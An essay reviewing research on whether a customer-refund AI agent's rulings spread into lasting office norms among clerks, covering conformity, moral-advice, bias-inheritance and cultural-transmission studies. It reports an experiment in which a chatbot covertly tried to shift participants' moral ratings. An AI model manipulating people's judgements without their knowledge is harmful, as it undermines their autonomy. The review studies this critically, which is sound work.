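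People seem to be poor at making this correction. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, 2019) compared conclusions that rested on several independent sources with conclusions that many reports had all taken from one source. Participants were equally confident in both, even just after saying that independent sources were more believable. The study didn't use case files, but the mistake is even easier to make in a claims queue, because hundreds of closed files don't look like one opinion repeated. Software that marks each file with the name of whoever decided it would help if clerks checked the name.

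### Success and prestige

A learner who can see results should copy whoever gets good ones. Approving a late refund pleases the customer immediately, but the cost appears months later in someone else's accounts, so an office that tracks customer ratings may overestimate the agent's success. The clerk may also generalise from the agent's other work. If it never misreads an order number, which shows only that it can read them, she may take this as a sign that it judges excuses well too.

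Prestige is a shortcut for learners who can't judge success themselves. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), describe it as deference that people freely give to the skilled in order to learn from them, unlike dominance, which rests on force. Newcomers can then find someone good to copy by watching whom others consult. An agent could therefore gain prestige because everyone asks it questions, even if it has no skill at handling refunds. In SurveyMonkey's *CNBC AI work survey August 2026* (2026), 23 per cent of workers who used AI had told a colleague to ask the AI before coming to them. Some of them were surely just busy, but the colleague still learns to take questions to the AI.

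Other evidence suggests that agents have little standing. The office workers who compared Team Agent to a talkative intern did not look up to it. But an agent with low standing may still influence people, as experiments on moral advice show.

### A machine in place of the majority

The closest adaptation of Asch's method is *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, divided 165 people into four groups, all of which answered 18 dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. One group answered without influence. Another joined a video call with six actors, who gave identical answers aloud. The other two groups believed they were hearing an AI system, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. For one of these groups the voice gave only its answer, and for the other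 it added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice chose an answer that most people would reject. Participants replied aloud and then filled in a private form.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The AI without reasons had clearly less influence, by 0.83 standard deviations compared with the human majority and 0.80 compared with the AI with reasons. With about 41 people in each group, the data can't establish that the AI with reasons and the human majority were equally influential. A rough 95 per cent interval for the 0.22 difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.65, so the human majority could have had a sizeable advantage.

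The measure has a more serious problem. The paper scores each person by the distance between their answers and a set of "predicted" ones, and treats a small distance as high conformity. But it also says that the predicted answers came from the control group, who answered without pressure. If so, a small distance would show independence, and the ranking of the three groups would be reversed. The published interpretation works if the predicted answers were the opposite of the control group's, and the interviews fit that reading. Participants who heard the AI without reasons called it soulless or badly trained, while several who heard its reasons said it knew more about ethics than they did. Even so, the effect sizes deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

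The gap between public and private answers is easier to interpret. Among people facing the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form. The figure was 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that didn't. People evidently felt they had to agree aloud with the humans but not with the AI. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Venerina and colleagues infer that those who heard the AI's reasons had changed their minds. That may be so, but matching answers alone don't prove it, because people who ignored the AI would also give the same answer aloud and on the form.

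Psychologists call it *normative influence* when people conform to gain others' approval, and *informational influence* when they conform because others seem to know the right answer. The experiment suggests that an AI exerts mainly informational influence. A clerk who copies the agent for that reason is treating its ruling as evidence about what to do, which does not yet make the ruling a norm.

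### Whether reasons matter

Having an agent record its decisions without arguments may do little to limit its influence on staff, as suggested by an experiment that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023 they asked people online whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will otherwise kill five. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The advice was for or against pushing, appeared with or without its argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards correctly identify both the adviser and the advice.

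| Source of the advice | Argument included | Approved when advised to push | Approved when advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice shifted the results by 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the name of the source changed them significantly. Participants who followed the advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the advisor's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument), but participants followed both about equally often. They also rated the same advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues think this is because people facing a dilemma between two bad options welcome any advice that lets them stop deliberating, and justify their choice afterwards.

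That explanation fits a clerk with forty claims to clear in a morning fairly well, but the experiment has limits. Everyone received advice, so it shows how judgments differed between the two recommendations but not how far either moved people from what they would have decided without advice. Nothing depended on the answer, and few participants can have had an established practice for the dilemma, which involved pushing a stranger off a bridge. ChatGPT had also stopped recommending either choice in this dilemma by the time the study ran, whereas a refund agent has to decide every claim.

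The two experiments found different effects of giving reasons. A plausible explanation is that the advice was harder to accept in Venerina's. Participants there heard a voice contradict common moral opinion twelve times, and when it gave no argument, they could blame poor training. Krügel's participants read one recommendation about a dilemma they found hard. If so, an approval on file without reasons may be enough to sway a clerk who has no view, but a clerk who thinks the claim is bogus will want to know why the agent approved it.

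Conversation gives a machine more ways to influence people than either design allowed. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain why people might be receptive. Listeners often resist moral persuasion because they suspect a hidden motive, and many assume that software has none. A chatbot can also answer each objection and stay consistent throughout a discussion. In the experiment, people who discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot moved towards the principles it had been given, whether those concerned duties or consequences.

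But AI participants don't always have much effect. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports on students who discussed a dilemma in small groups, some with a supportive AI, some with a contrarian one and some with none. Words about care made up 8.25 per cent of the text in groups with the contrarian AI and 7.84 per cent in groups without an AI. That is a small difference for an AI designed to disagree, though the study measured the words students used and not what they decided.

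### What an office adds

Clerks see an agent's rulings all day, often when they are supposed to be checking them, whereas a laboratory participant sees an AI's answer once and is asked to think about it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether what an employer calls an AI system affects how people check its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 23 per cent said that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Everyone in a given field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

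Over the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did affect managers whose employers already had agents on their organisation charts. When these managers believed that ALEX-3 had written the documents, their accuracy score (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct) was about 16 per cent lower than with the "AI tool" label. Their likelihood of asking for a further review rose by 22 percentage points, from 50 per cent, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They also assigned themselves about 9 points less of the responsibility, and assigned most of that to the AI instead. The "human employee" label had no comparable effect.

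Some press coverage left out the result for the full sample. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the lower error detection as if it applied to everyone, whereas HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* notes that the label made little difference for most managers. The affected subgroup was also small. If it made up 23 per cent of participants, only about 60 such managers were assigned to each label. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and personal use of AI did not account for the pattern, but employers had not put agents on their charts at random.

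The experiment measured checking, using errors that had right answers, so it bears only indirectly on copying. A reviewer who looks less closely at a late claim will usually leave the agent's ruling in place, so more of the files that other clerks consult will show the agent's default. The extra requests for review work against this, because another person then sees the claim. They also make it hard to attribute the result to trust in the machine. Wiles told HCAMag that the managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road".

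Workers often use AI output with little change. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* draws on a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, who reported using 66 per cent of AI outputs as they were or with minor edits, and largely redoing 5 per cent. Good drafts need few edits, so these figures don't measure carelessness.

### Whom staff ask

Clerks who used to settle a doubtful claim by asking a colleague may now ask the agent instead. They would then lose one way of learning how their colleagues think. Most of the figures on this shift come from companies with a commercial interest in it.

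MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in June and July 2026. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74 per cent of regular AI users now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59 per cent seek second opinions from colleagues less often. Forty-six per cent said they know less about how their colleagues approach problems. MyIQ cautions that the survey does not establish that AI weakens workplace relationships. Adobe, a software company that sells agents to businesses, surveyed over 1,000 full-time employees who use AI every week. According to Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help*, 68 per cent take easy questions to an AI agent and 4 per cent to their manager.

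These percentages are of people who already use AI a good deal. Gallup found that 52 per cent of American workers use it in their jobs at all, and 15 per cent use it daily. A SurveyMonkey poll run with the broadcaster CNBC suggests less reliance on AI. It found that 6 per cent of AI users turn to it first when they meet a task, 58 per cent try to work things out themselves first, and 30 per cent don't use it for problem-solving. The surveys are compatible, because someone can think about a claim alone, get stuck, and then ask the chatbot instead of a colleague.

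The 46 per cent figure, if it holds up, matters most here because a clerk who no longer hears how her colleagues decide has to infer it from the files. The table of three clerks' counts showed how far the agent's share of those files can mislead her.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nia Nixon and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, on how people interact with each other when an AI joins the conversation. Eighty students in 33 groups had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr", a persona running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the main results. The AI talked most in all 16 of its groups but added less new information than the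 students. Students working with it scored 0.065 for responsiveness, which measures how far a person's messages take up what others have said, compared with 0.098 in the all-human groups. They also felt that influence was less equally shared. The AI's contributions were taken up about as much as a student's.

The comparison is weakened because students in the AI groups had one human partner and the others had two. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the AI was a small model with a fixed, talkative persona, and that the students were strangers with no established ways of working. The original study did not measure whether groups adopted the AI's view of the rescue, but it makes it plausible that an agent can weaken the competing influence of colleagues even when it has nothing new to contribute.

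The agent's design seems to matter. In online discussions described in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), people replied to each other 0.48 times per participant without AI, 0.35 times with generic AI agents, and 0.50 times with agents that had distinct personas. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people in mixed groups aimed many of their criticisms at the AI participants because that felt easier, although they found the human contributions more valuable. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found in two randomised experiments that exposure to an AI changed people's language, attention and shared understanding when they dealt with one another. A clerk might therefore pick up the agent's way of describing late claims, such as "delivery-related delay", from a colleague before she picks up its rulings.

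### Why they might not copy it

People can also be quick to dismiss a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015, after finding that people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. Judging an excuse is such a task. Krügel and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed, since other studies found a preference for algorithms or no difference.

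Late refunds complicate the prediction because aversion grows when people see errors, and nobody can point to an error in a ruling on an ambiguous claim. The agent is more likely to lose credibility over a clear mistake, such as sending a customer's refund to the wrong card, and clerks may then trust its judgement less in general.

Experience is probably a stronger protection. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that lay people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Events would later prove those forecasts right or wrong, which isn't the case for refund decisions, so the result applies to refunds only by analogy. It suggests that an office of long-serving clerks would copy the agent less than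 one with high turnover. A firm that stops hiring juniors because it has agents might therefore, for a while, have the staff least likely to learn from the agents.

The deepest objection is that an agent is a tool, and people don't usually look to tools for how to behave. When a photocopier prints double-sided by default, a clerk doesn't think it wants her to save paper. The agent won't gossip about her if she refuses a claim, and the Sberbank interviews suggest people know this. On this view, she may use the agent's ruling or overrule it, but she won't feel she ought to match it.

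A clerk may still copy the agent because she takes its rulings as evidence of what her employer wants. Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2006 that people read a default option as a recommendation by whoever set it, for example when an employer enrols new staff in a savings plan automatically. A clerk who sees the agent approve 90 per cent of late claims every week, with no complaint from head office, could reasonably conclude that head office wants about 90 per cent approved. In the retailer's case she would be wrong, because nobody at head office chose the figure.

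## Whether the influence lasts when the agent is gone

If the refund agent went down for a month, the clerks in the formerly strict office, who have been approving 90 per cent of late claims with its help, would have to decide alone. They would probably approve fewer than 90 per cent but more than their old 40 per cent. The third premise holds only if much of the increase remains, which would show that the clerks had internalised the norm and were not just relying on the agent.

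An outage alone would be poor evidence, because a new manager or a run of late deliveries could also have changed the clerks' rulings. In a sound test, all the clerks first rule on a batch of claims before seeing the agent. A random half then work with it while the others carry on as before, and finally everyone rules unaided on fresh claims. If the first group goes from 40 to 70 per cent and the second from 40 to 45, the agent accounts for 25 points of the first group's rise. The delay before the last batch also matters, since a clerk who has spent all morning with the agent may still be acting out of habit that afternoon.

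Such a test would detect what Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call *belief offloading*, in which a person's belief comes to depend on an AI. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's output, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations. This differs from delegation, in which the AI gathers material but the person keeps the final judgement. In the paper's workplace example, a manager reviews job applicants with an AI's ranking, lets the ranking shape what the team expects, and eventually adopts its criteria.

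The paper is conceptual and has no data, but its last condition is close to internalisation. That condition also explains why a researcher can't just ask clerks whether the agent has influenced them, since a person can feel that she reached a belief alone even when it depends on an AI's output.

### Errors that outlast the adviser

The most direct evidence comes from a series of experiments that began with *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, which stood for tissue samples, and diagnosed an invented disease according to which colour was in the majority. Some saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI above each sample. These diagnoses were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. Those samples were among the harder ones, though people working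 without the AI seldom got them wrong.

The first experiment, with 169 students, showed only that people followed the bad advice while they had it. In the second, 199 people recruited online judged 60 samples with or without the AI and then 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people did one half of the task with the AI and the other half alone, in either order. The unaided parts of the second and third experiments included five samples split exactly 50/50, which had no correct diagnosis and had never been labelled by the AI.

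*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) ran three more versions. The last compared people who had used the AI with 78 who never had. The table gives the results, with the control group's figure in brackets. The error rates cover only the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

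| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after its withdrawal | 50/50 samples judged the AI's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 58% (43%) |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third | 37% (7%) | 33% (7%) | 74% (53%) |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 76% (39%) |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third, no warning | 35% (4%) | 24% (6%) | not given |

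Subtracting the control group's error rate roughly separates reliance on the AI from lasting influence. In the second experiment of 2023, the AI added 29 points to the error rate while it was present and 13 after it was gone, so about 45 per cent of the effect remained. The share that remained was 58 per cent in the 2026 experiment, 74 per cent for the medical students and 87 per cent in the third experiment of 2023. The last figure is the least certain because its control data come from people starting the task, not from people who had already judged 40 samples.

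Participants varied widely around these averages. In most of these groups the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Because the scale stops at zero, this suggests that many participants repeated few or none of the AI's errors, while others repeated most of them. Noticing the errors was not enough to prevent people from repeating them. In the third experiment of 2023, 81 per cent of participants said that they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice. Practice didn't help much either. Vicente and Matute had expected people who began alone to resist the AI later, but these participants' error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent once they had its advice. Long experience may still protect a clerk, since practice on forty samples is far less than ten years in a refund office.

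What the participants had learned is less clear. They may have stopped looking closely while the AI was there and taken a while to start again, or they may have picked up a new rule for that kind of sample. The 50/50 samples favour the second explanation, since inattentive people would guess, with no reason to lean the AI's way.

However, the unaided samples came straight after the assisted ones, and the 2026 online versions took about 13 or 14 minutes in total. The 2023 paper refers to influence "in the long term", but its design can't establish that. As evidence from real jobs, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians began to decide differently after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Nobody had intended this, and the clinicians seem to have worked out intuitively what the model based its predictions on. Glickman and Sharot also found that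 people who repeatedly used a biased AI became more biased themselves (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence closer to the refund office, with a longer delay and a less clear-cut subject. In the study, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Some were set at work, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant.

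After rating a scene, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed what had happened and secretly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenes again. The averages below are for the 26 people who had both high and low ratings among the scenes the chatbot discussed.

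| Scenes | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Rated high, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues conclude that a brief conversation changed people's moral values for at least two weeks, and that the effect grew. The growth is doubtful because none of the changes between the second and third ratings of these scenes was statistically significant.

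The larger problem is regression to the mean. Any rating reflects partly a settled opinion and partly chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading. Some unusually high ratings are due to chance, so high ratings will tend to fall when the person rates the same scenes again, and low ratings will tend to rise. The chatbot had instructions to lower every rating above 5 and raise every rating below it, so it always argued in the direction the ratings would have tended to move anyway.

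The flat averages for the control scenes don't rule this out, because they combine high and low ratings that drift in opposite directions and cancel out. The study's overall persuasion score has the same flaw. It counts any move in the chatbot's intended direction as a success for the scenes the chatbot discussed, while rises and falls in the control scenes offset each other.

Some arithmetic shows how much drift would be enough. Let *m* be the average rating and *r* the correlation between two ratings of a scene made two weeks apart with no persuasion in between. A scene first rated *x* will then receive, on average, about

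*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

If *m* is 5.5, close to the control average, an *r* of 0.66 would produce the whole two-week fall in the high ratings, from 7.48 to 6.81, while the rise in the low ratings, from 3.19 to 4.67, would need an *r* of 0.36. If *m* is 6, the fall would need an *r* of 0.54 and the rise 0.47. Teng and colleagues don't report this correlation. A value around 0.6 would not be surprising for single ratings of scenes that people feel unsure about. The people who tested these scenes beforehand rated their confidence at only about 4 to 5 out of 9. A value below 0.5 seems less likely, so a low correlation is a less likely explanation for the rise in the low ratings, although that rise is based on 26 people.

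The researchers anticipated this problem and divided the control scenes into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over five minutes, but the ratings of scenes the chatbot had discussed did. This is fairly good evidence that the conversation had an immediate effect. It doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments caused the change, because talking about a scene with anyone for five minutes might soften an extreme first reaction, and no group discussed the scenes with a neutral partner.

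Their check on the two-week result is much weaker, because it compares the second rating with the third. Between those ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. They take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. Testing whether the effect lasted requires comparing the first rating with the third, for scenes that started equally high with and without persuasion, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. For the low ratings, the same check found no significant difference between persuaded and control scenes.

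A small design change would have avoided this problem by randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency, regardless of the first rating. Regression to the mean would then have affected both groups equally, and any difference between them after two weeks would have come from the arguments.

Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer deserved to be punished, which is closer to making a ruling than rating immorality is. On the overall measure, the chatbot's effect on punishment was modest after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later. Similarly, a clerk might come to think better of late claimants but still refuse them.

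Unlike a refund agent, this chatbot had been told to persuade, but a clerk sees the agent's rulings far more often. Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions wore off within about three days. If an agent's influence faded that fast, clerks would soon fail a test without the agent, but the agent would renew its influence each morning for as long as it was running.

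### Words that people keep using

Researchers can look for lasting influence outside the laboratory in unscripted speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, using software to select episodes that sounded spontaneous. They took words that ChatGPT uses more than people do and compared speakers' use of them with a forecast based on other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

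In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its forecast between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar increase in talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers may have scripted those talks.

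Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below the forecast, while "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" stayed common. The fall began at about the time that OpenAI released GPT-4o, a newer model, for free, and as the public learned to recognise "delve" as a mark of AI writing. Speakers may have dropped the word because they didn't want others to think a chatbot had written their lines. If so, concern about what other people would think ended a habit that AI had introduced. Workers might likewise drop a default they had learned from an agent if their office looked down on "ruling like the bot".

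Podcasts can't show whether a speaker took a word from a chatbot or from another person, and most speakers could still use a chatbot between recordings. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Random assignment makes it clear that the AI's word choice caused the difference, and the new pictures show that people weren't just repeating old descriptions. But the gap was only three minutes, and choosing one synonym over another has no consequences for the speaker.

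An agent's influence can also last without any copying. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis in which some people playing a bargaining game believed that their choices would train an AI. They rejected unfair offers more often, even at a cost to themselves, and continued to do so later when no AI was involved. They had no AI decisions to copy, so they had most likely formed a habit. A clerk who keeps approving claims after the agent is gone may also be acting from habit. A researcher would need to ask her what she thinks of the claims to find out whether her judgement has changed.

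### When there is no error to correct

The tissue-sample experiments measured errors, which people can unlearn if they find out about them, but participants received no feedback during the main task. A doctor who kept making the same mistake would eventually hear about it from a laboratory or a patient, so a bias acquired from an AI should weaken in practice. A clerk gets no such correction on ambiguous claims, so the agent's influence could last longer on her than on the doctor. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared people who received feedback with people who did not.

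The 50/50 samples come closest to ambiguous cases, and the second of the 2026 experiments suggests that such cases are harder to protect from the AI's influence. Vicente and Matute warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those participants made fewer errors on the samples that the AI had got wrong, both with and without its advice. A warning encourages people to check the advice, but the 50/50 samples gave them nothing to check it against, and there the warning made no significant difference. On those samples, 59 per cent of judgements followed the AI with the warning and 66 per cent without it.

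Still, a 50/50 sample is ambiguous only because it contains no information, whereas a late refund request has reasons on both sides. An experienced clerk has her own view of how much a delayed parcel or a sick child should count, and she may return to it when the agent is gone. The study's participants had no earlier view to return to, because the disease they diagnosed was invented.

None of these researchers measured what participants believed about other people, so none of the results shows a norm in the full sense. Guingrich and colleagues draw on a psychological model in which a person's beliefs, her evidence, and what she thinks others do and expect are connected, so a change in one can shift the rest. Under this model, a clerk who comes to favour approval might begin to assume her colleagues favour it too. Teng and colleagues could have checked for this by asking participants, before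 the conversation and again two weeks later, how most people would rate the manager who promoted his relative.

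## How a copied ruling spreads to colleagues and newcomers

A clerk who has come to favour approving late claims, even without the agent, has changed only her own judgement. The fourth premise is that her ruling spreads to colleagues and newcomers, and that they come to expect it of one another. The most informative person to study would be a recruit who never works with the agent and joins after the clerks who first copied it have left. If she still learns from her colleagues that late claims are approved, the practice has become an office norm.

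No known study has followed a ruling on an ambiguous case from an agent to an employee and then to another employee. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory groups whose members change over time, and from public code, where programmers leave a dated record of small style choices.

### A planted standard

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used Sherif's wandering light to test how long a group would keep a planted standard. People who judged the light alone said, on average, that it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell seated newcomers with actors who called out 15 or 16 inches, and the newcomers' estimates rose. After each round, a new participant replaced one member of the group. The actors left first, then the earliest participants, until nobody in the room had ever met an actor.

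The inflated standard lasted four or five generations after the last actor left, counting each replacement of a member as one generation. It shrank until the groups gave much the same estimates as people who had judged alone. Every newcomer heard the older members' estimates but could also see the light, and what they saw pulled nearly all of them toward lower estimates. Even a weak pull can remove most of the exaggeration over time. If each newcomer gives 80 per cent of the weight to the group's standard and 20 per cent to what they see, the exaggeration loses a fifth of its size in each generation, so about a third remains after five generations and a tenth after ten.

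Jacobs and Campbell called this pull "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". They concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition, and that beliefs that last must have some value for the people who hold them. Later experiments fit this view. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) found that groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy over several generations but soon dropped a more complicated alternative. Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif (1976) found that the more arbitrary a planted standard was, the faster it faded.

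Approving 90 per cent of late claims is less arbitrary than saying that a motionless light moved 15 inches, since there are decent reasons for leniency. How long the 90 per cent rate would last without the agent depends on what recruits would do before anyone influenced them. If most new clerks would approve about 70 per cent, because they remember being customers, the office would drift down towards 70 and not back to 40. The old rate of 40 per cent may itself have been a tradition that recruits had to learn. In that case, part of the change would last because the agent moved the office towards what newcomers were already inclined to do.

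Unlike the actors, the agent also doesn't leave. A closer version of the experiment would keep one actor in the room permanently, calling out 15 inches to every newcomer. The standard would then probably settle above four inches, but the group would now have the actor's help in maintaining it.

*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of research methods, contrasts two kinds of experiment. In a typical transmission chain, each group learns from the one before it, generations do not overlap, and information passes only from earlier participants to later ones. In a typical replacement experiment, generations overlap, each newcomer can learn from several people, and newcomers can influence the people who were there first. Offices are much more like replacement experiments. A recruit with firm views could make veterans stricter again. A recruit who picked up the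 agent's default in a previous job could bring it into an office that has never had an agent.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would keep what they had learned from a machine after the machine was gone. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on a network of 12 nodes. Each player made ten moves between nodes, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. Players could see only the links out of their current node.

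The obvious strategy was to take the best link available each time, which could earn 200 points a move and 2,000 in all. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points. Seven moves at 400 points, minus the 150 lost, made 2,650. People rarely tried this. One participant wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, small neural networks trained for about five minutes on a large number of practice games. All three machines had learned to take the early losses. None of the 195 people in the first generations worked this out.

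Each later participant practised alone on two networks and then saw the average scores of five players, drawn at random from the previous generation. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They picked one player, watched that player's moves on a network, repeated them, and tried the same network themselves. They did this for four networks before solving four new ones alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

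A random draw of five players out of eight misses all three machines only once in 56 times, so almost everyone in the second generation could choose a machine as a teacher, and 90 per cent did. By the fifth generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. People were still using the strategy at the end in nine of the 15 mixed populations, but it had died out in the other six. Nobody found it in 14 of the 15 human-only populations. In the remaining one, one person found it and it spread to four others.

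This is the strongest evidence for the fourth premise, because the players in the last three generations had never watched a machine, so those who learned the strategy got it from other people. Many also understood it. After watching their chosen player, about 40 per cent of people in the mixed populations described the deliberate losses in writing, compared with 2 per cent in the other populations. Only the researchers saw these descriptions, so people weren't writing them to teach anyone.

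The figure of nine populations may overstate how widely the strategy spread. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a population as having kept the strategy if its best player in the last generation averaged more than 2,000 points. One player out of eight was therefore enough, but a workplace where one clerk in eight is lenient doesn't have a norm of leniency. The average advantage of the mixed populations also fell, from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth, so some of the machines' influence was fading even though the strategy was better than anything people had found alone.

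The researchers also had to adjust the game a good deal before people could pass the strategy on. In the first pilot, participants couldn't repeat it even after seeing it. In the second, only four out of ten managed it with written instructions. Other versions were so easy that people found the strategy without help. *Machine culture*, an earlier article by some of the same researchers, treated machines as sources of new practices. The pilots suggest that machines can play this role only when people can learn the practice but would seldom invent it.

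A ruling on a refund meets only half of that description, because anyone can learn to approve a claim but nobody needs a machine to think of it. One of the retailer's offices was already approving 80 per cent of claims before the agent came, so the agent only makes an existing practice more common. For the practice to spread beyond the agent's own files, clerks who already know the alternative would have to adopt it, and they lack the reason to switch that the players in the experiment had.

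### Copying without a score

That reason was the score, as nearly 87 per cent of participants chose the best scorer on their list. This is a pure case of copying the successful, but a ruling on a late claim has no score.

Brinkmann and colleagues explored the importance of visible success in a computer simulation with 20 generations of 20 simulated learners. Each learner chooses a teacher with a probability proportional to

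exp(*r* / *τ*),

where *r* is the teacher's score and *τ* measures how little attention the learner pays to scores. If one of two teachers scores 1 and the other 0.5, the learner picks the better one 99 per cent of the time when *τ* is 0.1, and 78 per cent of the time when it is 0.4. Random noise in the scores has a similar effect. In the simulation, strategies that were hard to learn failed to spread or last when learners paid too little attention to scores, or when the scores were too noisy. If all teachers have the same score, *τ* no longer matters and the learner picks at random.

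A simpler calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that three players in eight start with the machine's strategy, as in the experiment, and that a learner who picks one of them as a teacher acquires it nine times out of ten. Nobody discovers it alone. If *x* is the share of a large population that has the strategy, and learners can see the scores of five possible teachers, the share in the next generation is

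0.9 × (1 − (1 − *x*)⁵).

If they can't see scores and choose at random, it is 0.9*x*.

| Generations after the machines | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 34% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% |

The strategy is equally hard to learn in both columns, and one attempt in ten fails. These failures accumulate without scores, but with scores learners make up for them because they keep finding people who have the strategy.

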